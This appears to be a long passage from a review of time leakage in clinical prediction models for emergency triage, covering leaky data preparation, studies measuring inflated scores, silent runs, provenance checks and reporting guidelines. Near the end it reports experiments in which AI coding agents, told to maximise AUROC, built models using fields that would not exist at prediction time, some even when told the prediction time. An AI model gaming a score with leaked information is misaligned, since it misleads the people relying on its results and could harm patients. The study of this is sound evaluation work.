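Automated checks can supplement the manual ones, but they have to compare the finished table with its sources. Yang and colleagues put 28 faults into their converted data, and their full set of checks found all of them, but it found only 13 without the 21 checks that compared different stages of the conversion. The researchers chose the faults themselves, so these results don't show how many unknown errors the checks would find. The drop to 13 is more useful, because a file can have valid dates and the right number of rows and still contain information from the wrong moment.

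### Safeguards at the source

This procedure reconstructs what staff could see, but it can't recover a version that the database has overwritten. Hospitals can avoid this loss by preserving the original version when they create it. The electronic triage card in Poznań does this for one form by locking on completion.

A snapshot does the same for everything a model might use. When the nurse completes triage, the software copies the visible record, with the exact time, to a separate file that nobody can edit. Developers add the label later, once they know what happened to the patient. In the man's case, the snapshot would still show level 3 and a heart rate of 94 even if the nurse had raised his level at 16:30.

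Snapshots also solve the problem of notes that staff extend over several hours, because they preserve the text as it stood when each snapshot was taken. Their main disadvantage is that a hospital has to start saving them before the study begins. It should also save more fields than the current model uses, since a future model may need others.

A hospital also produces this evidence simply by running a model live. Johns Hopkins developed the best-documented example, starting with *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage More Accurately Differentiates Patients With Respect to Clinical Outcomes* (2018), a study of 172,726 past visits. AHRQ's *HopScore* describes how the developers then built the tool into the electronic record at two sites.

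In *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins, explained to Brooks how the triage software works. The nurse enters the patient's details, complaint and vital signs as usual. When the nurse moves to the next screen, the software adds any active medical problems from the record, calculates the risks and recommends a level from 1 to 5. The nurse can accept that level or choose another, though most hospitals allow a difference of only one level.

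According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*, the tool runs in seconds, before the nurse assigns the triage level, so the model cannot use that level or a later blood test.

Live use does not prevent leakage in the training data. The list of active problems needs the most care. If developers extract the list from old records years later, it may include a problem that a clinician added during or after the visit. A model trained on such lists would receive shorter ones at triage. Hinson says that the tool can also recognise when a patient has no history. In the training data, "no history" would have to mean that none existed at triage, since many new patients acquire a history during the visit.

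*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) reports on the use of a triage tool in three emergency departments of one health system. The tool predicted critical care, emergency surgery and admission from age, sex, means of arrival, five vital signs, complaint and active problems. Across 170,723 visits in the 180 days before and after its introduction, the share of patients in triage levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. The paper attributes 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

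Few triage models have results like these, from real use with inputs that existed at triage. But the results describe how the departments worked, not how accurately the tool ranked patients, and a comparison of two periods can't rule out the effects of other changes. Some of the paper's authors work for the group of companies behind the tool. The earlier project at Johns Hopkins had mixed results on similar measures. Patients saw a provider 10 minutes sooner and staff decided on admissions 58 minutes sooner, but the time from arrival to discharge did not change.

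A hospital can measure the model's accuracy in live use by running it silently for a few months. The software stores each prediction at the end of triage without showing it to the nurse, and researchers later compare the predictions with the outcomes. Mass General Brigham similarly hid its sepsis scores from staff.

Developers can also take their training data directly from the triage software. This removes most of the ways later information can get into the data, provided that the software stores each form as the nurse completed it. *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm* used 22,272 visits from a hospital's electronic triage system and reached an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.843 for a reference model. In a later prospective study, staff mis-triaged 0.9% of patients with the model's help and 1.2% with the usual system, but it would take a large study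 to distinguish a difference this small from chance.

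## How much leakage inflates reported performance

A time cut-off usually lowers a model's score on old records because it removes information that helped the model. Few researchers have measured the size of the drop. Most of them studied patients already admitted to hospital, often in intensive care, and apparently nobody has run a full experiment on a triage model.

### Diagnosis codes that give away a death

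In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital using only diagnosis codes from the same stay, which coders finalise after discharge. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They held back a fifth of the admissions for testing and removed any test patient who also appeared in the training data. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and two methods based on decision trees reached 0.971 and 0.973.

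The most influential codes explain these scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. Codes for palliative care and for a do-not-resuscitate order were the two most important inputs to one of the tree-based models. Staff usually know that a patient is dying before a coder can assign any of these codes.

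A less obvious code, for a scratched cornea, ranked 17th in importance in the other tree-based model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians who have time to document a minor eye injury probably have a stable patient. But scratched corneas are also a known complication in sedated patients on ventilators, so the code might equally mark the sickest patients, and the ranking doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered predicted risk.

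The study has no leak-free model for comparison, so the 0.976 does not show how much leakage inflated performance. Some of the codes also describe long-standing illnesses, such as diabetes, that staff would have known about on arrival, and the study did not separate the effect of these codes from that of codes for later events. Developers cannot easily separate them in MIMIC, which has no times for the codes. Some hospital data include a "present on admission" flag, but coders assign it after the codes.

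Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar for prediction models built on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV and reviewed the 100 eligible models with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an event in the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it.

These are among the most cited studies in the field, so other researchers have probably copied their methods. The flaw is present in 40% of the studies, but the share with badly wrong results may be smaller. A model that uses codes only to count chronic illnesses may have gained very little from them, and Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 models without the codes. They suspect that studies on private hospital data are at least as bad, but acknowledge that they have no evidence.

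### One model, two ways of preparing the data

Yang and colleagues, who developed the EHR2Trace software, compared leaky and clean data directly. They predicted death for 131,007 patients in MIMIC-IV from what the record contained 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours after admission, using logistic regression on counts of each code in the patient's history. They counted a patient as having died if the recorded date of death was no later than one day after discharge, which was true of 4,185 patients (3.2%).

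They prepared the data under two main rules. Under the "filtered" rule, an entry counted only if both its event time and its availability time had passed. Under the "backdated" rule, all the diagnoses from the stay also counted as known from admission. This imitates a common mistake, in which a developer converting a table of diagnoses without times gives each one the time of admission. Everything else, including the patients, labels and training method, stayed the same.

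They then tested each model on both versions of the data for 13,052 patients whom they had kept out of training. Six hours after admission, the results were:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Filtered | 0.829 | 0.222 |
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 | 0.654 |
| Backdated | Filtered | 0.642 | 0.071 |
| Filtered | Backdated | 0.721 | Not reported |

A developer who made this mistake would have published the result in the second row. A hospital that used the same model on new patients would have got a result close to the third row, because no diagnosis from the current stay exists six hours after admission. When the model ranked a patient who died against one who survived, it put them in the wrong order in 3.5% of all such pairs in the flawed test and 35.8% in the fair one.

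The AUPRC fell even further, to 0.071, only about twice the 0.032 expected from ranking patients at random. Averaged across thresholds, about two thirds of the model's alerts were correct in the flawed test, compared with about one in fourteen in the fair one.

Waiting longer before predicting did not remove the problem. The model with filtered data improved from 0.829 at six hours to 0.863 at 48 hours, as expected, since staff had learned more about the patients by then. At 48 hours, the backdated model scored 0.694 on filtered data. In its own flawed test it scored 0.963, almost the same as at six hours, because its data included the diagnoses from the start.

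### Inflated scores and damaged models

An inflated score is higher than the model would achieve with the data available in real use. A damaged model performs worse in real use than a model trained properly on the same patients. Leakage can cause both, and the experiment by Yang and colleagues measures them separately. If S(a, b) is the AUROC of a model trained on data prepared by rule a and tested on data prepared by rule b, then:

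inflation = S(backdated, backdated) − S(backdated, filtered) = 0.965 − 0.642 = 0.323

damage = S(filtered, filtered) − S(backdated, filtered) = 0.829 − 0.642 = 0.187

The difference between the two is 0.136, which is also the gap between the flawed study's 0.965 and the sound study's 0.829. Researchers who remove a leak, retrain the model and report both scores see only this gap. In this case, the gap is less than half the drop in performance that a hospital would have seen after buying the leaky model.

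Retesting the leaky model on data that excludes information recorded after triage would correct its inflated score, but the model would still perform poorly until it was retrained on such data.

The leaked codes cause the same problem as the lactate column in the earlier example. The model relies on them, so their absence lowers the predicted risk for every new patient, including the man with abdominal pain at 14:16.

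Codes from earlier stays may have added to the problem. If the software counted old and current diagnoses in the same column, as the description of the inputs suggests, the backdated model would have treated respiratory failure from two years ago as current. A similar effect could explain why the properly trained model did worse in the fourth row of the table, where it received more information than it had in training. Yang and colleagues note that this combination does not match any realistic use.

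Leakage can inflate a model's reported score without greatly reducing its performance on properly filtered data. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on data filtered by event time alone, so that it saw some laboratory results before staff did. When they tested it on properly filtered data, its AUROC was within 0.012 of the clean model's. This result is reassuring for models that run six hours or more after admission, when an hour's delay affects only the newest results. At triage, the same delay would affect nearly every laboratory result from the current visit.

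Leakage can also make a model worse. Developers might train a language model on histories that physicians wrote after triage and test it on genuine triage notes. The test score would not be inflated, but the model might perform worse than one trained on triage notes.

The experiment included only admissions that lasted at least 72 hours, which nobody can identify at six hours. This kept every patient in hospital for all four predictions, but it excluded patients who died in the first three days, whom an early warning is meant to help, and those who recovered quickly. It also excluded most emergency patients, who leave within hours. The data came from one hospital and the experiment used one simple type of model, so the 0.187 loss in performance may not carry over to methods that handle missing information better.

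The filtered data may also contain a small amount of later information, because the software can't date changes to part of an entry. If so, the true score at six hours is somewhat below 0.829 and the gap is a little larger than 0.136.

### Leaks that made less difference

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) corrects a mistake in an earlier model by the same researchers, which predicted death in hospital for patients still in intensive care 48 hours after arriving there. An audit found that the model's inputs included the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

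The model's measurements were all timestamped and limited to the first 48 hours. But length of stay was stored without a timestamp, alongside age and sex, so filtering by time could not remove it.

Uddin and colleagues retrained two versions of the model without the leaked information. The AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834 in one and from 0.840 to 0.820 in the other. This drop of about 0.02 only approximates the leak's effect, because they also changed the scaling of the age and sex inputs. The leak added more than 0.02 if the new scaling helped the model, and less if it hurt. The estimate therefore doesn't clearly bound the leak's effect, although they write that it does.

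The effect is small partly because length of stay is only loosely related to death. Every patient in the study had already stayed 48 hours, and a long stay can end in discharge or death. The model also had two days of vital signs and laboratory results, which contained much of the same information.

The leak did not change which of the two versions scored higher. The earlier paper's comparison with a poorly built logistic regression probably misled readers more than the leak did. That regression had an AUROC of 0.769, but a properly built one reached 0.887 to 0.888 on patients from later years. The researchers' redesigned model reached 0.896 to 0.900 on those patients, slightly below a standard gradient boosting method. Removing the leak alone would not have corrected the claim of a large advantage over logistic regression.

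Leakage had a larger effect in a study outside hospital care. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ten types of model that screen for heart disease using survey answers. With all the answers, every model had an AUROC of 0.891 to 0.893. Removing two answers that exist only after a diagnosis lowered each model's AUROC by 0.049 to 0.051. The models differed by less than 0.005 both before and after the removal, so the choice of algorithm did not cause the inflation, and switching algorithms would not have revealed it.

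Wrong timing can also make no practical difference. *TWICE* (2026) describes a model that forecasts the course of intensive-care patients. The model used markers for the type of each clinical note, but not the text. The researchers first dated each marker by when the clinician provided the service, which for 10% of the notes was before the note existed. Moving every marker to the time staff first filed the note changed the average AUROC across 44 prediction tasks from 0.8444 to 0.8434. Across all 47 tasks, performance fell on 24, rose on 21 and stayed the same on two, which looks like chance. The result might have been different if the model had read the notes.

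Şakiroğlu and Çolak come closest to measuring how much leakage inflates performance in emergency data. The AUROC of their model at arrival fell by only 0.004 without the home-medicine lists that staff completed late.

| Patients and label | Leaked information | AUROC with the leak | AUROC after removal and retraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays of 72 hours or more, death | Diagnoses from the same stay | 0.965 | 0.829 | 0.136 |
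| Survey respondents, heart disease | Two answers given after a diagnosis | 0.891 to 0.893 | 0.840 to 0.844 | About 0.05 |
| Intensive care, death in hospital | Total length of stay | 0.853 | 0.834 | About 0.02 |
| Emergency visits, admission | Home medicines listed after arrival | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.004 |
| Intensive care, 44 different outcomes | Note markers dated too early | 0.8444 | 0.8434 | 0.001 |

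The size of the effect seems to depend mostly on how closely the leaked information matches the label and how much of it the legitimate inputs already contain. "Brain death" is nearly another name for the outcome, while a list of home medicines adds little to the patient's age and complaint. The last column measures only the gap between two separately trained models. Only Yang and colleagues tested a leaky model on clean data, so the drop in performance for the other leaky models is unknown.

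### A COVID-19 rule based on last blood samples

In 2020, Yan and colleagues used blood tests from 485 patients in Wuhan to develop a simple rule for predicting which COVID-19 patients would die. The rule used lactate dehydrogenase (LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases), lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) and C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation). It became a well-known example of the problem with last values. Karthikeyan, Garg and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data in *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* and explained that the original rule was trained and tested only on each patient's final sample.

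The rule was therefore trained on blood samples drawn close to death or discharge, but a physician seeing a new patient has only an early sample and can't know whether it will be the last.

Yan and colleagues tested the rule on earlier samples and reported 94% accuracy seven days before the outcome. Karthikeyan and colleagues object that samples taken close to the outcome dominated this test. The F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of deaths caught, was 0.97 one day before the outcome but 0.68 at 17 days. Part of that drop may come from a different mix of patients, since only people with long illnesses have samples from that early.

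Karthikeyan and colleagues trained new models on samples from every day of the stay, which is a better design because it includes early samples as well as late ones. Their best model, which used five inputs, had an accuracy of 96% overall and 90% as early as 16 days before the outcome. But the test set had only 71 patients, all from the same hospital, so these figures are uncertain.

Replies to the original paper followed within a year. In *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*, Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues applied the rule in the Netherlands. It failed to validate there, according to *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* cites another reply, by Dupuis and colleagues, on the rule's "limited applicability" in intensive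 care. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reports that the rule predicted death with 88% accuracy in 120 Indian patients, but severity with only 65%.

These failures don't show how much the final samples inflated the original score, because the patients, their treatment and the share who died all differed between countries. The blood markers may also predict less well in other groups of patients. The study that reported the Dutch failure built its own model from the same three markers plus age and sex, and the model's AUROC was 0.91 in the first group of patients but 0.60 in another.

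The rule's design was wrong for early warning, but there is also evidence that its three markers were useful early on and were not just a product of that design. *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, a study of patients in China and Germany, built one decision tree from samples taken at admission and another from final samples. At admission, LDH alone sorted 87% of the Wuhan samples with more than 96% accuracy. The tree for the final samples was simpler, which fits the idea that prediction gets easier close to the outcome.

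### What the cases suggest for triage

The inpatient figures do not transfer directly to triage. A triage model has a complaint, a few vital signs and perhaps some medical history, whereas the intensive-care models had up to two days of measurements. Later information can therefore add more to a triage model, so the same kind of leak might inflate its score more.

An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the score a triage model reaches without leakage limits how much a leak can inflate it. For admission, Şakiroğlu and Çolak reached 0.801 with the stricter medicine count, and Konieczka and colleagues reached 0.835. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* reports 0.861 for 526,145 visits to two academic hospitals, with inputs available "at or right after triage", which could include some later data. *Machine learning to predict hospital admission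 at triage in paediatric emergency care*, which pooled studies of children, found 0.84. For critical outcomes, the landmark study in Luzhou found 0.833. A leak could therefore raise scores like these by at most 0.14 to 0.20.

Some emergency data contain leaks that would raise a model's performance almost to the maximum. In MIMIC's emergency module, the hospital-stay number would predict admission almost perfectly, and lengths of stay affected by the old bug would predict it nearly as well. Billing codes from the visit would probably improve predictions of admission less than they improved predictions of death, because many diagnoses, such as pneumonia, lead to admission for some patients but not others.

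A moderately inflated score is harder to recognise than a suspiciously high one because scores also vary between hospitals. The leak-free scores above differ by 0.06, three times the effect of the length-of-stay leak in intensive care. A triage model with a small leak at a hospital where admission is hard to predict could therefore have a lower AUROC than a leak-free model elsewhere.

Other faults can inflate reported performance as much as a moderate leak. When Konieczka and colleagues tested their main model on the same visits they had trained it on, the AUROC for admission was 0.868, compared with 0.826 in cross-validation. The difference of 0.042 is due to overfitting and is ten times the effect of the late medicine lists in Boston.

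The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC is lower when only predictions made before clinicians acted are counted. This drop does not measure leakage, because the orders the model used were already in the record when it ran.

Leakage is likely to distort results most for rare outcomes. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the flawed data preparation raised the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.965, while the AUPRC nearly tripled. A department deciding whether its nurses could handle the alerts from an intensive-care model would care mainly about the share that are correct. If that share was measured on leaked data, the department could get far more false alarms than it expected.

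Whether leakage also harms a triage model in use depends on what happens to the missing inputs. If a model requires the last heart rate recorded in the department, the engineers who install it will probably notice that no such value exists at triage. They would have to remove the input and retrain the model, which would fix the problem before the model was used on patients. Inputs for which "nothing yet" looks like a normal value are more dangerous. Counts of medicines, tests or diagnoses are zero for a new patient, and the software would accept those zeros without an error. Yang and colleagues also represented the missing codes as zeros, so their backdated model is a reasonable approximation of this case.

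Researchers could measure this in emergency data with the same four-way test. They could train one model on triage information alone and another on triage information plus later data, such as the last vital signs and the number of medicines dispensed. They would test both on the finished records and on the records as they stood at triage, for every patient who completed triage. MIMIC's emergency module has most of the data they would need, because it stores triage data separately from later events. Repeating the test with one leaked input at a time would show which inputs affect performance most.

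## Finding leakage in a finished model or a published study

The four-way test requires the training data and the freedom to retrain the model. A hospital that is offered a finished model rarely has both, and the reader of a journal article usually has neither. Several weaker checks are still possible, some using only the paper and others using the data. The most reliable one requires a hospital to run the model live.

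### Scores that look too good

The quickest check is whether the score is plausible compared with those of models that had richer data. When Ramadan and colleagues predicted death from diagnosis codes alone, their models outscored published ones that used the same database and many more kinds of input. That should raise suspicion even in a reader who doesn't know when coders assign the codes. A fixed limit, such as suspecting any AUROC above 0.95, doesn't work well because some outcomes are much easier to predict than others.

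This check misses moderate leaks, and it can miss large ones too if the outcome is rare and the paper reports only the AUROC. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LeakBench*, a set of automatic checks for clinical prediction models, using 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. Their models predicted death from what was known 24 hours after admission. Adding length of stay, procedures and laboratory results from later in the stay raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07.

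Leakage can raise a model's AUPRC much more than its AUROC. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 patients die. A model without leakage ranks 980 of the 9,800 survivors above every patient who died and the rest below, so its AUROC is 0.90 and its AUPRC is about 0.09. A leaked field then moves 100 of the patients who died to the top of the list and leaves the order otherwise unchanged. The AUROC rises only to 0.95, because those 100 patients already ranked above 90% of the survivors. The AUPRC rises to about 0.57, because the first 100 alerts are now all correct, whereas the first 980 were all false before.

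Bao and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which credits a model for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. If staff act on any predicted risk above 5%, the MIMIC model with leaked fields seemed as useful as one that found about 14 of the 20 deaths in every 1,000 admissions with no false alarms. Without the leaked fields, it seemed as useful as one that found 8 or 9.

### The strongest features

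Many papers list the inputs that most influenced the model, and a reader can check that list for fields that staff fill in after triage. This works when a field's name makes the leak obvious, as with the codes for brain death and palliative care that Ramadan and colleagues found.

The list is harder to interpret than those examples suggest. In the same logistic regression, a code for transient visual loss multiplied the odds of death by 96, almost as much as the palliative care code, and a code for acute sinusitis multiplied them by 37. Neither visual loss nor sinusitis has an obvious connection with dying. A clinician could notice such oddities, but only someone who knows the record system can judge which fields staff complete late.

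Feature lists also usually name the features but not when they were recorded. Heart rate looks like a sensible strongest feature for a triage model whether the value is the 94 that the nurse measured at triage at 14:14 or the 118 recorded at 16:30.

Software can automate part of the search. The package by Korkmaz scans inputs for suspicious links with the label, looks for near-duplicate patients, and compares the model's score with scores on shuffled labels. These tests can't distinguish a leaked input from a legitimate input that predicts the label well, because both are closely linked to the label and both stop being predictive when the labels are shuffled, so someone still has to find out when the value entered the record.

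### Removing inputs and moving the cut-off

Retraining a model without a suspect field shows how much the field contributed. When Bao and colleagues removed the fields that did not exist at admission, the AUPRC of an AI-built model fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on records from 12 Chinese hospitals. A fall is not itself evidence of leakage, because removing a good legitimate predictor also lowers the score. The check can also miss leakage, because it covers only fields that somebody already suspects, and other leaked fields can make up for the one removed.

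A researcher can check for leakage without suspecting a particular input by moving the cut-off earlier. This means rebuilding the inputs as they stood at an earlier time and testing the model again, as Kamran and colleagues did with the Epic Sepsis Model. For a triage model, a useful cut-off is as early as the minute after registration. For the man with abdominal pain, that is 14:03, when the record held his age, sex, means of arrival and medical history. If the AUROC is nearly as high then as at 14:16, an input without a recorded time, such as the hospital-stay number, is probably revealing the outcome.

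A gradual fall in performance is harder to interpret, as it was for the Epic model. Any entry that staff backdated to before the new cut-off remains in the inputs.

### Testing on the record as it stood at triage

A more direct test is to give the model only what staff could see at the time of prediction. The language-model studies of triage lacked a comparison in which one model reads both early and late text about the same patients. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) came close to this in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, but they predicted the diagnosis rather than the urgency.

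Zhu and colleagues used 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. Four open language models had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses after reading one of four texts:

| Text | Correct diagnosis | Correct with diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary that a language model wrote from the hospital record, as some benchmarks do | 39.7% | 36.1% |
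| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The later texts made the task much easier. Deleting the names of diagnoses, which benchmark builders usually filter out, did not change the size of their advantage over the triage record. Much of that advantage came from symptom words such as "melena", the black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simpler text classifier on the summaries. Deleting any one group of words (diagnoses, tests, treatments, events in hospital or medical history) changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. With all five groups deleted, it was still 14 points more accurate than the same kind of classifier trained on the chief complaint.

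The way researchers mask words can itself create a leak. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each diagnosis term with a placeholder, the classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, presumably because the placeholder showed where a diagnosis had been. Accuracy did not rise when they deleted the terms instead.

The researchers wrote down their predictions before testing another 1,091 patients from the same hospital. The advantage of the later texts was 11 points for the summary and 18 for the discharge history, slightly less than in the first group.

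These differences are upper limits on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC has no physician's note from the time of arrival, and a patient might well have told a nurse about black stools. The triage version also included some information recorded after triage, because its medical history came from the discharge summary, and this may have reduced the difference.

A leaky test can still rank models correctly. Six AI systems that could order examinations scored 7 points higher with the summary and 12.5 points higher with the discharge history than with the triage version, but their ranking hardly changed. A reader could reasonably use such a benchmark to choose between two models, but not to estimate either model's accuracy.

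### Full records and stepwise inputs

Some kinds of leakage leave the final score unchanged. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) divided 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital into an average of 4.8 checkpoints each. At every checkpoint, an AI system had to give a working diagnosis and recommend tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient. In the stepwise condition, it received only the results available by then. In the full-record condition, it received all the results of the stay from the start, but not the clinicians' conclusions, and it was told which point in time to decide for.

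A separate language model judged each decision by what was knowable at the time. Across five AI systems, the results were:

| | Full record | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an acceptable final diagnosis | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| Admissions with at least one unacceptable decision before the end | 88.7% | 55.3% |
| Earlier decisions that already named the final diagnosis | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Earlier decisions that were defensible at the time | 41.9% | 69.7% |

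An evaluation based on the final diagnosis would have found no difference, because both conditions provide the same results at the last checkpoint. Comparing the earlier decisions with the final diagnosis would even have favoured the full record.

The systems used the future results. Each result had a random four-character code, and in 52.8% of the earlier full-record decisions the system cited the code of a result that did not exist yet. Naming the decision time in the instructions did not prevent this, and researchers who give a language model the whole chart and ask it to imagine being at triage should expect the same problem.

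The percentages in the table are less certain than that count. When clinicians re-rated a sample of the stepwise decisions, they agreed only weakly with the judge on which ones were unacceptable (kappa 0.28). The judge also rated twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as the clinicians did. Because the judge used the same standard for both conditions, the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

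### A silent run on live data

The strongest check is a silent run on live data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes one at the University of Michigan, using a model that made daily estimates of inpatients' risk of a *Clostridioides difficile* gut infection. The run lasted from July 2020 to June 2021 and covered 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of them with the infection.

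Comparing the live score with the previous year's score on old records would mix two effects, because the patients changed as well as the data source. Ötles and colleagues therefore extracted the same year's stays again from the research database, once the records were complete:

| Data | AUROC | Brier score (error of the predicted probabilities, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Research database, previous year | 0.778 | 0.163 |
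| Research database, year of the live run | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live data, year of the live run | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 in total, which splits into two parts:

change over time = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

change of data source = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

The model ranked patients slightly better in the new year, but slightly worse on live data than on the finished records of the same patients. Leakage would show up in the second comparison. Almost all the deterioration in the Brier score came from the change over time.

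To find the cause, Ötles and colleagues took the live data from the first half of the run, when the AUROC was 0.769, and replaced one group of inputs at a time with the research database's version. Replacing the medication history raised the AUROC to 0.787, replacing the medicines from the current stay raised it to 0.774, and replacing the vital signs lowered it slightly.

Some of the differences were ordinary leakage. Staff revise the start and end dates of medicines as plans change, and the flag for an abnormal laboratory result can appear up to a day after the result. The finished record contains these later values. Other differences were engineering faults. The two systems processed the same hospital location codes differently, and the live system failed to run on 10 days. A gap between live and retrospective scores therefore shows that the data differ, but not that the model has a leak.

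The evidence is also weak because there were so few infections. The 95% interval for the total gap ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so the gap could have been zero. Evaluators can collect evidence on triage models faster. A department with 200 visits a day and critical outcomes in 2.1% of them would record 188 such outcomes in about 45 days.

A silent run would not expose a model that depends on clinicians' own actions, because orders and triage levels exist in live data too.

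### Checking provenance

Another approach is to ignore the scores and ask where each input came from. The leakage check in LeakBench labels each field in the source data as available at the prediction time (1) or not (0). A calculated input gets the lowest label among its sources:

A(calculated input) = min A(source)

An input calculated from other values passes the leakage check only if all of those values were available at triage. For example, heart rate divided by blood pressure passes if both are triage readings, but fails if the heart rate is the last one recorded in the department. An input with no declared sources also fails.

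Bao and colleagues compared the provenance check with a filter that searches for suspicious field names. They used synthetic hospital data with three leaked fields, and a simple procedure that selects whichever inputs raise the AUROC. The procedure chose all three leaked fields in each of 10 runs, and both checks detected them. The researchers then renamed the fields, for example changing "length of stay" to "severity_index", without altering the data. The procedure chose the same fields, but only the provenance check caught the leak, in all 10 runs. It also caught a leaked field hidden inside a combined risk score.

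A false declaration can pass the provenance check because the check uses an input's declared sources, not its values. Suppose a developer computes a "severity score" using the number of medicines dispensed during the visit but declares only age and triage heart rate as its sources. Both declared sources have the label 1, so the score passes. Bao and colleagues tried this kind of false declaration, and it passed the check, as they had expected.

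Catching a false declaration requires tracing the calculation. LeakBench can extract the sources from the code that built the input if it has access to that code. The last step of the cut-off procedure also works, because deleting the medicines would change the false "severity score".

The check also doesn't cover averages calculated over all patients before the data is split, or mistakes in the availability labels. Bao and colleagues assigned those labels themselves, and independent clinicians have not yet confirmed them.

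### AI agents that choose the inputs

Developers can now leave the choice of inputs to AI agents, in which a language model writes and runs code to build the prediction model. Bao and colleagues gave agents the synthetic data and the task of predicting death in hospital. One version of the instructions asked only for the highest possible AUROC. The other also told the agent to predict at admission and to use no later information. The table shows how many runs used a leaked field:

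| Model and date of test (2026) | Told only to maximize the score | Also told the prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The incomplete instructions explain most of this choice. The first version did not rule out leaked fields, and those fields do raise the AUROC. The simple selection procedure, which uses no language model, also chose them, even when set to maximize the AUPRC. Claude Fable 5.1 found that the fields raised the score but left them out because they would not exist at admission.

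This evidence has several limits:

- The data were synthetic, and the prediction time was hospital admission, not triage.
- With 10 runs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.
- The researchers ran Claude Fable 5.1 through a chat interface, with only three runs per condition and different tools.
- The August tests have no surviving logs, so nobody can check them in detail.
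- An earlier September batch with DeepSeek produced unusable answers in 9 of 20 runs. The researchers then allowed the agents more steps, and the table shows the later batch. The usable answers from the first batch pointed the same way.

The newer models followed the instruction about prediction time better than the older ones, but the researchers also changed the test software and settings between August and September, so the improvement may not come from the models alone.

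In the August tests, when an automatic checker reported the violations and let the agent revise its model, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor GPT-4o kept a leaked field in any of 10 runs. In a separate test, removing the flagged fields and retraining was enough, without using a language model for the repair.

### What a paper should report

Two guidelines cover the timing of a model's inputs, or predictors. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, includes the definition of each predictor and how and when it was measured. PROBAST+AI (2025), a tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies, covers whether the predictors would be available when the model is meant to be used.

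The PROBAST+AI question is more useful for triage than the TRIPOD+AI request. Researchers who report only the time of the blood draw may meet the TRIPOD+AI request, but a reviewer still can't tell whether the result was available at triage. Bao and colleagues based LeakBench's rules partly on these guidelines, but note that neither requires an automatic check like theirs.

Ramadan and colleagues propose that papers also include a short "variable availability statement" that gives the source and timing assumptions for each class of variable and explains how those assumptions fit the model's intended use. For a triage model, it might read: "Vital signs and complaint come from the triage form as the nurse saved it. Home medicines come only from lists that staff charted before triage ended. Past diagnoses come from visits at least 30 days earlier, because coders may take weeks to finish."

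Such a statement would have exposed the use of same-stay billing codes, because it could not truthfully have described them as known at admission. But it is still a declaration, so it has the same weakness as the declared sources in LeakBench. Ramadan and colleagues therefore also recommend that clinicians and data specialists review the origin of each variable, and that developers rely only on the time when the system stored it. Codes from earlier stays also need care, because a hospital may edit them while settling a bill with an insurer.

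No review seems to rate emergency triage models on when their inputs became available. Ramadan and colleagues found that 40% of studies used same-stay codes, but those studies predicted events during a hospital stay, so the figure may not apply to triage.

A reader of a triage paper can ask:

1. At what moment does the model make its prediction, and would a nurse recognise that moment without knowing the outcome?
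2. Does the paper give the time when each input became visible in the record, or only the time of the event?
3. Which inputs have no time at all, and why did the researchers keep them?
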